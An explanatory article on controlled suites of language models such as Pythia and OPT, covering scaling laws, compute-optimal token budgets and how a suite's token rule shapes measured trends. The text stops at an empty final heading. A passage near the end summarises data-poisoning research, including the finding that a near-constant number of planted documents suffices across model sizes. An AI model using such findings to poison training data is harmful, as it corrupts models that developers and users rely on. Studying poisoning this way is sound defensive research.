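# Fixed-token and compute-optimal suites of language models, and what each shows about scale

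## Parameters, training tokens and compute

A controlled suite is a set of language models that one team trains at several sizes with a single recipe, so that researchers can attribute differences between the models to scale. Examples include EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's OPT, Cerebras Systems' Cerebras-GPT and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series, which includes Olmo 3. AI safety researchers use such suites to study whether a behaviour, such as reciting training data or favouring stereotypes, gets better or worse as models grow.

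Scaling up a model can mean adding parameters, training text, or both. Within each of the Pythia and OPT suites, every model size is trained on the same amount of text, while in Cerebras-GPT the amount grows in proportion to parameter count. In Olmo 3, both the amount of text and the training schedule differ between sizes. Two studies of different suites could therefore report different trends without either being wrong.

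### Pretraining, loss and the case for suites

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), a large set of numbers that start out random. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, an optimisation algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has had none of the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that developers save partway through pretraining so that others can examine the model at that point.

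A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss, the average prediction error per token on held-out text, which the model did not train on. Lower is better. The error for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 8 per cent gives about 2.53. Because the loss is averaged per token, it also depends on how the text is split into tokens. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) therefore converted every loss to a common vocabulary before comparing models from different teams.

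Comparing unrelated models is a poor way to learn about scale, because too much changes at once. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, compared models from several laboratories and found that Google's PaLM generally did better than others of the same size. They could only speculate that better and more varied training data explained the difference. A suite keeps such factors constant. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found no existing suite that combined public models and data, a documented training order shared by every size, and consistent design decisions across several orders of magnitude. They built their own, and put consistency ahead of getting the best performance out of each model.

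One decision remains even then, which is how much text to give each size.

### Counting size, data and cost

Parameter count, written N, is the number of trained weights in a model. Some researchers leave out the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out because the trends were cleaner that way. The choice greatly affects the count for small models but hardly matters for large ones. The Pythia model labelled 70M has only 18.9 million parameters outside its embeddings, whereas the 12B model has 11.3 billion. N here includes the embeddings unless the text says otherwise.

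The number of training tokens, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in pretraining, counting repeats. A model that goes through a corpus of 200 billion tokens one and a half times has D = 300 billion.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, and Kaplan and colleagues supplied the approximation that everyone uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The approximation ignores the operations that depend on how much preceding text the model uses, which are a small share of the total for most models.

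Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a day and a half on hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is 20. The same compute could train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens (a ratio of 5), or one with 500 million parameters on 40 billion tokens (a ratio of 80). The three models will not be equally good. The compute-optimal split between N and D is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

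### How two budget rules arose

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls along smooth power laws. With plentiful data, each doubling of the parameter count N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They concluded that a growing compute budget C should go mostly into model size, with the best N rising as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27.

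Developers then built much larger models and barely changed the amount of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest models of the time. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 billion, which is between 1.7 and 0.5 tokens per parameter. The 2020 exponents implied that a model ten times larger should get a little over twice the text, but a constant 300 billion tokens was close enough to become a convention, and the suites followed it. Zhang and colleagues designed OPT to match GPT-3, and Biderman and colleagues matched Pythia's token count to both. A suite whose models are all trained on the same number of tokens is called a fixed-token suite.

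Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question with over 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of sizes for four different lengths and noted, for every amount of compute, which run had reached the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and varied the model size within each. At a given budget a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one gets too little text, so the loss traces a valley whose floor marks the optimal size.
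- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, of which more below.

The estimated best N was proportional to C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. An exponent of one half means that N and D should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2 times, which keeps the ratio between them constant. The value of that ratio is a separate finding. From their first method, Hoffmann and colleagues projected 8.0 billion tokens for a model of 400 million parameters, 20.2 billion for 1 billion and 1.5 trillion for 67 billion, or 20 to 22 tokens per parameter. These results led to the rule of thumb of 20 and to the idea of a fixed-ratio suite, in which every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter.

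"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its prediction once at full scale, by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and beat it on nearly every evaluation. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, because it compares only two models, which also differed in optimiser and in the mix of training text.

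Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's very different result to the learning rate, which sets how far training shifts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a planned run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, and a loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the same model would reach on a shorter schedule of its own. This made short training look less effective than it is. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), trace the gap mainly to the 2020 study's omission of embedding parameters from its counts, combined with the small size of its models. They found that a single constant learning rate for each model size was enough to reproduce the newer result, though their own models had at most 5 million parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language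 Models* (2024) supports part of their account with about a thousand times the compute, and adds the length of the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero) as a further cause. The equal-proportion result looks better supported than Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of why the earlier study missed it.

Dey and colleagues independently tested the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and also found roughly 20 to be the most efficient. This figure is empirical and depends on the data. Other researchers have found a lower ratio to be best when the training text is of higher quality.

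Compute-optimal training accounts for the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it, so it isn't always the best choice. A team that expects to run a model constantly may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text, because each answer then takes less compute. Training on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal is called overtraining, though the term doesn't imply a mistake. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their 7B model on 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining alone, more than forty times what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest.

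### The loss formula

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues rests on a formula that predicts the final loss from N and D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast each extra loss falls as N and D grow, while A and B set its starting size.

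The formula also gives the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends only on N. It is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which is where one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. The optimal N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal D as C^(α/(α+β)). The ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as C grows if α and β are equal, and rises if α is larger.

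Small errors in the exponents therefore matter, and the published exponents were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the training runs, so they recovered the data from a figure in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. They repeated the fit on 240 of these points, leaving out five outliers, which were models trained on extremely few tokens for their size.

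| Constant | As printed in 2022 | Unrounded 2022 value | 2024 refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Besiroglu and colleagues identified two faults. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original team averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values, as the team later confirmed. At Chinchilla's scale, the 2022 constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the way the team trained Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, so all three methods now agree.

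In the worked case of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded 2022 constants give 1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477, and the refitted ones give 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356. Both sums come to 2.53, but the last term, the part of the loss due to limited data, is a third larger in the older fit. The formula's total is therefore more reliable than its split between the effects of size and data.

The formula also simplifies by adding its two penalties, so going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The 2020 study used a formula in which N and D interact, and *Skaling* (2026) restores that interaction. On one large collection of runs, the newer formula's error was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula when predicting larger models and under half when predicting longer training, although the two errors were nearly equal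 at the farthest extrapolation. The additive version is still widely used, for example as the main case in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating such laws.

### Four suites at a glance

The ratios below are total training tokens divided by total parameters, using the counts that Biderman et al., Zhang et al., Dey et al. and Ettinger et al. give for their own models. The Olmo 3 token counts cover all three stages of base-model training, including both of the parallel 100-billion-token runs that the team averaged to make the 32B model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the parameter count of the Olmo 3 7B model as 6.8 billion.

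| Suite | Sizes | Token rule | Lowest tokens per parameter | Highest tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | About 300 billion at every size | 25 (12B) | About 4,300 (70M) |
| OPT | 125M to 175B | About 300 billion at every size | 1.7 (175B) | 2,400 (125M) |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B | About 20 per parameter | 20 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Set separately: 6.08 trillion (7B), 5.8 trillion (32B) | About 180 (32B) | About 890 (7B) |

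## What each token rule makes a scale trend measure

Every suite shows how a behaviour changes as models grow, but the token rule determines how the amount of training data changes with model size. On a plot with parameter count N on the horizontal axis and training tokens D on the vertical axis, both on the same logarithmic scale, a fixed-token suite is a horizontal line. A fixed-ratio suite is a line that rises at 45 degrees, because D doubles whenever N does. Models trained with the same compute C lie on a line that falls at 45 degrees, because C depends on the product of N and D.

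### Four effects of scale

Take a behaviour with a score, such as the percentage of test prompts that a model completes with something harmful, so that a higher score is worse. Let a be the change in the score when N doubles and D stays the same, and b the change when D doubles and N stays the same. If a suite adds k doublings of D for every doubling of N, its score changes by a + k × b per doubling of N. Four effects follow:

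- **Size effect at equal data (a).** This is the slope of a fixed-token suite, where k is 0.
- **Data effect at equal size (b).** Measuring it takes models of one size that have trained on different amounts of text, so the finished models of a fixed-token suite give no information about it.
- **Joint effect (a + b).** This is the slope of a fixed-ratio suite, where k is 1.
- **Trade-off at equal compute (a − b).** Here k is −1, since each doubling of N has to halve D.

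Other values of k are possible. The 2020 exponents of Kaplan and colleagues imply a k of about 0.37.

The table shows how much the choice of token rule matters for two invented behaviours. Its last three columns give the change in score, in percentage points, per doubling of N.

| Behaviour | a | b | Fixed-token suite | Fixed-ratio suite | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
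| Y | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"Behaviour X gets worse with scale" is true in both suites, though X worsens three times as fast in the fixed-ratio suite. For a developer deciding how to spend a fixed amount of compute, the reverse is true, because a larger model trained on less text behaves better. Behaviour Y worsens at the same rate as X in the fixed-token suite, so that suite can't distinguish them, but Y doesn't change in the fixed-ratio suite. If Y's b were −2 instead of −1, Y would improve by a point per doubling in the fixed-ratio suite.

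The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead readers. Doubling N doubles compute in a fixed-token suite but quadruples it in a fixed-ratio suite, so the slopes per doubling of compute are a and (a + b)/2. For behaviour X these are 1 and 1.5, which makes the suites look much more alike than on a graph against N, where the slopes are 1 and 3.

More training data can make a model worse at some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, followed a series of Anthropic models through 15 checkpoints up to 400 billion tokens. At every model size, accuracy on three tasks fell as training went on. One of the three, NeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions that contain a negation. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) also found models whose performance deteriorates during pretraining, but it tested only tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse,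 so it doesn't show how common the effect is on other tasks.

### Loss on the compute-optimal frontier

For loss, unlike other behaviours, a and b must be equal along the compute-optimal frontier, which Hoffmann and colleagues traced through the points with the lowest loss for each compute budget. If a model on the frontier moves along its equal-compute line, so that N grows by a small fraction t of a doubling and D shrinks by the same fraction, the loss changes by about (a − b) × t, where a and b are now the local slopes of the loss.

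If a − b were negative, a slightly larger model would reach a lower loss for the same compute, and if it were positive, a slightly smaller model would. Neither is possible if the model already has the lowest loss available for that compute, so a must equal b, and size and data contribute equally to the local fall in loss. A fixed-ratio suite that runs along the frontier therefore has a local slope of a + b = 2a, twice that of a fixed-token suite crossing the frontier at the same point.

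The proof needs only a smooth loss, room to move in both directions, and compute proportional to N × D. It doesn't rely on any particular formula, but a formula gives a check. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the usual additive loss formula with both exponents set to one third:

L = 1.542 + 331/N^(1/3) + 918/D^(1/3)

The parameter count N excludes embeddings here. With equal exponents, the loss for a given compute is lowest where the parameter and token terms are equal, at about 21 tokens per parameter. A model with 15 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens is close to that ratio. Doubling either its parameters or its tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.028, and doubling both lowers it by 0.056. Doubling both also quadruples compute, which is twice as far along a logarithmic compute axis as doubling it, so the fixed-token and compute-optimal suites have the same local slope.

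### Why other behaviours don't follow the rule

The proof works because the frontier is defined by minimising loss. The D that minimises loss need not minimise stereotyping or the recitation of training data, so a and b for those behaviours can take any values at the same point, including values with opposite signs. But if a behaviour depends only on loss, its a and b are the slopes of the loss multiplied by a common factor, so they are equal wherever the slopes of the loss are equal.

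Even ordinary capabilities do not benefit equally from extra parameters and extra tokens at the compute-optimal model size, the one with the lowest general loss for its budget. Extra parameters help factual recall more, and extra tokens help code more. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets of factual questions or code. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the models with the lowest general loss, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

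Roberts and colleagues tested whether factual questions needed more parameters than code because of the training mix, which was about 58 per cent fact-rich documents and 20 per cent code. They varied those shares at their smallest budget, and factual questions still needed more parameters when the shares were equal. A larger share of relevant text increased the best model size for both skills. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. Changing the validation set, the text used to measure loss, also changed the best parameter count by more than 30 per cent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 per cent at the three largest.

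In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) used public leaderboard scores for 30 model families to estimate a few underlying skills, letting each depend on log N, log D and the product of the two. For 10²¹ operations, their fit puts the best model for "reasoning" at 930 million parameters and 180 billion tokens, and the best for "knowledge" at 160 million parameters and about a trillion tokens. Knowledge therefore favours data in this fit, unlike in the experiments of Roberts and colleagues, where it favours parameters.

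"Knowledge" means different things in these studies, though. *Sloth* measures it with school science and common-sense tests, while Roberts and colleagues used trivia and examination questions. Many of the optima in *Sloth* are also at the edge of the range the fit allowed, and its model families differ in much more than N and D, so the controlled runs are better evidence on direction. For a safety behaviour that nobody has tested in this way, there is little basis for guessing whether a or b is larger.

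### Why a fixed-token trend flattens

In the loss formula, a larger N shrinks only the size term. The data term stays where the token budget put it, so a fixed-token suite approaches a floor above the one that unlimited size and data would reach. With exponents of one third, each eightfold increase in N halves the size term:

| Parameters | Loss at 300 billion tokens | Change from row above | Loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Change from row above |
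|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.34 | | 2.88 | |
| 1 billion | 2.01 | −0.33 | 2.21 | −0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1.84 | −0.17 | 1.88 | −0.33 |
| 64 billion | 1.76 | −0.08 | 1.71 | −0.17 |

The improvements shrink in both suites, but towards different limits. The fixed-token suite can never get below 1.68, which is 1.54 plus a data term of 0.14. At 64 billion parameters it has only 0.08 left to gain from size, however large the next model is. The fixed-ratio suite is heading for 1.54 and has twice as much left. (The last row extrapolates well beyond most of the runs behind the formula.)

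On logarithmic axes the contrast is plainer. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M of tokens to parameters, assuming equal exponents for size and data:

L = E + (p × M^η + q × M^−η) × C^−η

E is again the floor, p and q are fitted constants, and η is half the shared exponent. With M fixed, the loss above E is a constant times a power of C, which plots as a straight line. Changing M shifts the line but doesn't change its slope. Models from 11 million to 411 million parameters, at ratios from 20 to 640, produced nearly parallel lines. Fitted to runs that used 300 times less compute, the formula also predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

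In a fixed-token suite, M falls as N rises, so each larger model lies on a different one of these lines and the suite traces a curve. A behaviour that follows loss will bend in the same way. If it levels off among the largest models, a researcher may conclude that scale has stopped mattering, when only extra parameters at 300 billion tokens have come to add little.

### When the size effect depends on the data

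So far a has been a single number for each behaviour, or at least one that doesn't depend on D. It need not be. Let x and y be the numbers of doublings of N and D from some reference model, and suppose that a harmfulness score changes by −x + 0.5xy. The size effect is then −1 + 0.5y:

- At the reference amount of text, each doubling of N improves the score by one point.
- At four times the text, size makes no difference.
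- At sixteen times, each doubling of N makes the score one point worse.

Three fixed-token suites that differed only in their budgets would support three contradictory claims. In a fixed-ratio suite starting from the reference model, y equals x and the score changes by −x + 0.5x². The score improves over the first doubling, returns to its starting value after the second and keeps getting worse, so the trend is U-shaped and a single slope can't describe it.

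Loss itself shows some interaction of this kind. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models on a grid of sizes (N) and token counts (D). They compared the losses of neighbouring models and found that, contrary to the additive formula, the gain from a given increase in D varied with N, and vice versa. Their formula therefore lets both the exponent and the coefficient of the data term change with model size. On larger or off-grid test runs, including one model of 25.1 billion parameters, its average error was 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for the additive formula. In their fit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters also rises steadily with compute, and 20 is right only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations. If so, a suite that keeps to 20 throughout stops being compute-optimal as its models grow.

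It is less clear how much this matters within the range of a typical suite. On 117 runs with code as the training text, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found an average error of 0.82 per cent with the interacting formula and 1.03 per cent with the additive one. The formulas differed more in the limit, with a loss floor of zero in one and about 0.22 in the other. The cube-root formula from *Neural Scaling Universality* is additive and was fitted to runs from Li and colleagues' own collection. However, the fit requires leaving out the 80 of 404 data points with the highest losses, and when the exponents are free to vary, the size exponent is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which does not match one third very well. The additive formula seems good enough to illustrate a trend, but using it to extrapolate is riskier.

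For other behaviours, N and D can interact far more strongly. *Inverse Scaling* reports that, over training, accuracy on a task called Into the Unknown stayed mostly flat in the smallest models, rose somewhat in intermediate ones, and fell in the largest. The sign of b therefore changed with N. Whenever b depends on N, a must also depend on D, because both express the same interaction. On another task, the largest model's accuracy changed direction several times in a single training run.

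Maia Polo and colleagues noticed a similar pattern across suites. On two difficult benchmarks, scores hardly rose with size in Pythia but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more text. This is consistent with size mattering more as D grows, but the families also differ in data quality and training recipe, so it is weak evidence that D is the cause.

### How often each model sees a document

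The paths account only for how much data a model is trained on, but memorisation and deliberate tampering also depend on which documents the data contains. If a document appears once in the training text, every model in a fixed-token suite that shares this text is trained on it once. In a fixed-ratio suite with 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 111 million parameters is trained on 2.2 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. If the smaller model's text is a random sample of the larger one's, it contains less than one per cent of the larger one's documents.

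When a larger model trains on more text than a smaller one, some documents may appear only in the larger model's training data. A test of whether the models can recite those documents would show a steep rise with size, even if both models were equally good at retaining the text they trained on. Researchers can avoid this by testing only documents that every model trained on, which limits the test to the smallest model's training text.

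Repeated data also complicates the token count. Biderman and colleagues note that the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text begin a second pass through their data at 207 billion tokens. By 300 billion, they have trained on a little under half the documents twice and the rest once. The repetition is the same at every model size, so it doesn't distort comparisons between sizes.

In a fixed-token suite, the number of harmful documents and their share of the training text can both stay constant across model sizes, but in a fixed-ratio suite only one can, because training tokens grow in proportion to parameters. If one document in a million is harmful, a model with twenty times the parameters is trained on twenty times as many harmful documents. If the number is constant instead, their share falls to a twentieth.

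Studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, have set the attacker's contribution either as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used a share. It estimated that someone editing Wikipedia could control up to 0.27 per cent of one public training corpus, and it left open the effect of model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which set the number of documents, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and found that the number an attack needs barely changes with model size.

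Over that range the training text grows about 22-fold, so the share of it that an attacker needs to poison falls to about a twenty-second. "Larger models need a far smaller share of poisoned text" and "model size makes no difference to the number of poisoned documents needed" both describe this result. The second description is the relevant one for an attacker who can plant a certain number of pages on the web. It is also more worrying, because it means the attack doesn't get harder as training sets grow.

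Runs at a single token-to-parameter ratio still measure only the joint effect of model size and clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed could stay constant because neither factor matters, or because larger models learn from fewer examples while the extra clean text dilutes the poison enough to offset this. These explanations predict different results for a small model trained on a very large amount of text.

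### Plotting behaviour against loss

When the effects of parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) are hard to separate, researchers can plot the behaviour against loss instead. If the behaviour depended only on how well a model predicts text, fixed-token and fixed-ratio suites would fall on the same curve and no longer disagree.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide the main evidence in favour. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule fitted to the length of its training run. In both experiments, when performance was plotted against loss, models of different sizes largely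 fell on a single curve for each task. On four of the harder tests, including school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise, regardless of model size. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models were mostly consistent with these findings, except early in the training of the largest one.

Gadre and colleagues similarly used loss alone to predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over a set of tasks to within one percentage point. Individual tasks were harder to predict.

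Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) give evidence in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with practically the same loss can differ in how useful they are for other tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models of various sizes until they had nearly reached it. They then measured usefulness by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. At this loss, scaling up the models improved the classifier's accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 per cent on three kinds of text. They explain this by arguing that training tends towards solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, that such solutions transfer better, and that larger models can find better solutions of this kind.

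Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only when loss is close to its minimum, which large language models are far from reaching, and that it concerns models adapted by further training, not models that respond directly to a prompt. Both points are fair, and most of the models that Liu and colleagues trained learned to fill in masked words rather than continue a text. But Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work, which Du and colleagues don't address, in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar loss.

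The results of Roberts and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the single curve. For a given compute budget, factual recall and coding are not both best at the model size with the lowest loss, as they would be if both depended only on general loss. The two findings may be compatible, because loss changes slowly near its minimum, so a noticeable shift in the best model size can change accuracy very little. Du and colleagues also judged by eye whether the points for different sizes overlapped, and the strong correlations they calculated could coexist with small, consistent gaps between sizes.

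Loss therefore looks like a reasonable axis for broad capability, within limits that Du and colleagues set out. Their curves each hold for one corpus and one tokeniser, and loss values from different corpora aren't directly comparable. Their 12 datasets test capabilities, not whether a model is toxic, biased or easy to manipulate. A researcher who uses loss to track such a behaviour should check whether models of different sizes with equal loss behave alike.

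The cube-root formula predicts the same loss for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens and one with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 58 billion tokens. A behaviour that depends only on loss would have the same score in both models. Memorisation of particular documents could easily differ between them, because the smaller model was trained on about five times as much text.

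## Pythia and OPT give every size 300 billion tokens

Because Pythia and OPT are both fixed-token suites, a trend across either one shows the effect of size at equal data, provided that nothing else changes with size. Pythia comes much closer to meeting that condition because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, kept its recipe nearly the same at every size. Meta changed parts of OPT's recipe from size to size, mostly to make training more efficient.

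### The Pythia recipe

Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a 207-billion-token version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models processed 299,892,736,000 tokens in 143,000 steps. Each step updated the parameters once, using a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens.

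The full Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokeniser, so the first copy of the suite trained on about 90 per cent of it. The second copy went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times. Within each copy, models of every size trained on the text in the same order.

The team saved each model 154 times: once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. Every model trains on the same batches in the same order, so at any given step the 70M and 12B models have processed the same text. EleutherAI also released a tool that rebuilds every batch, so researchers can look up which documents a model had trained on by any checkpoint. Using these resources, Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7 per cent of several training runs with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, which lowered the models' measured gender bias. They also found that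 a passage's place in the training order hardly affects whether the 12B model memorises it.

The table shows the main differences between the sizes. Layers are a model's successive processing stages, and width is how many numbers represent each token inside it. The last two columns show 299.9 billion tokens divided by the total parameter count in the model's name and by the count without embeddings, respectively.

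| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter | The same, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 0.001 | 4,280 | 15,900 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 1,870 | 3,530 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 730 | 990 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 300 | 370 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 210 | 250 |
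| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 110 | 120 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 43 | 47 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 | 26 |

Pythia models have two separate vocabulary tables, or embeddings, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them. Together these make up nearly three quarters of the 70M model's parameters but only a few per cent of the 12B model's. The slope of any trend with size therefore depends on whether embeddings are counted. The suite spans a factor of 171, or 7.4 doublings, by total parameters, and a factor of about 600, or 9.2 doublings, without embeddings. The same change in a score is therefore about a fifth smaller per doubling when embeddings are excluded. Most of the discrepancy comes from the step between the two smallest models, which is 2.3-fold by total parameters and 4.5-fold without embeddings. Biderman and colleagues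 recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses.

### What still varies between Pythia sizes

Within one copy of the Pythia suite, all eight models train on the same documents in the same order, see each document the same number of times, and use the same batch size and number of steps. A difference between two models can't come from any of these, but it could come from the learning rate, which falls more than eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. This is normal practice because larger models tend to need smaller updates. A comparison between Pythia sizes is therefore also a comparison between the learning rates that developers consider suitable for them.

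The models' shape also varies with size, but not smoothly. The 1.0B model has 16 layers, fewer than the 410M model, and is twice as wide. If a behaviour depends more on depth than on total parameters, its trend could have a kink at 1.0B that parameter count doesn't explain.

Because Pythia uses the same batch size for every model, its models with under a billion parameters train with batches four to eight times the usual size, which earlier work had advised against. Biderman and colleagues had no trouble training them, and the models' benchmark scores were close to those of OPT models of the same size. There is little sign that the large batch harmed the small models.

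The models' distance from the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is harder to dismiss. Pythia's 12B model has 25 tokens per parameter, just above that ratio, while the 70M model has more than 200 times as many tokens as the ratio would give it. The additional training seems to have harmed the smallest models, though extra text is usually harmless. In the first copy of the suite, the 70M model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, fell from 21.4 per cent at step 93,000 to 18.5 per cent at the end, and the 160M model's fell from 36.8 to 32.8 per cent. The 12B model improved from 68.4 to 70.5 per cent over the same steps. The two smallest models also got worse in the deduplicated copy. Repeated passes over the data can't explain the decline in both copies, because the first copy never started a second pass.

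The two small models also declined on SciQ, a set of science questions, though not on every test. For some abilities, the last third of Pythia's training therefore widened the gap between small and large models by making the small ones worse. A researcher who draws a line through the final scores will attribute all of that gap to size. This is correct at 300 billion tokens, but the final scores aren't the best a 70M model can do, because the same model did better with a third less text.

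### Why EleutherAI trained the suite again

EleutherAI replaced the first version of the Pythia models with the current one on 31 March 2023, because the training settings had differed between sizes more than intended. The original 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million, which halved the number of steps for the same text. The learning rate fell to 10 per cent of its peak by the end of training for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models.

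The second flaw could produce a false scale effect, because any jump in behaviour between the 2.8B and 6.9B models could have come from the change of schedule. The new version corrected both flaws, added checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and used a faster implementation of attention. Training both copies of the suite twice took about 544,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s.

Biderman and colleagues repeated all their analyses on the new models and report that the findings held. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B*, benchmark performance also did not differ between the versions. These results are reassuring about ordinary capabilities, but a study of other behaviour that used the first version would need its own check.

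Early papers may also use older names for the Pythia models. Until January 2023, the 70M model was called "19M" and the 12B model "13B", because the old names either left some or all of the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count or followed the names of comparable models.

### How much depends on the random seed

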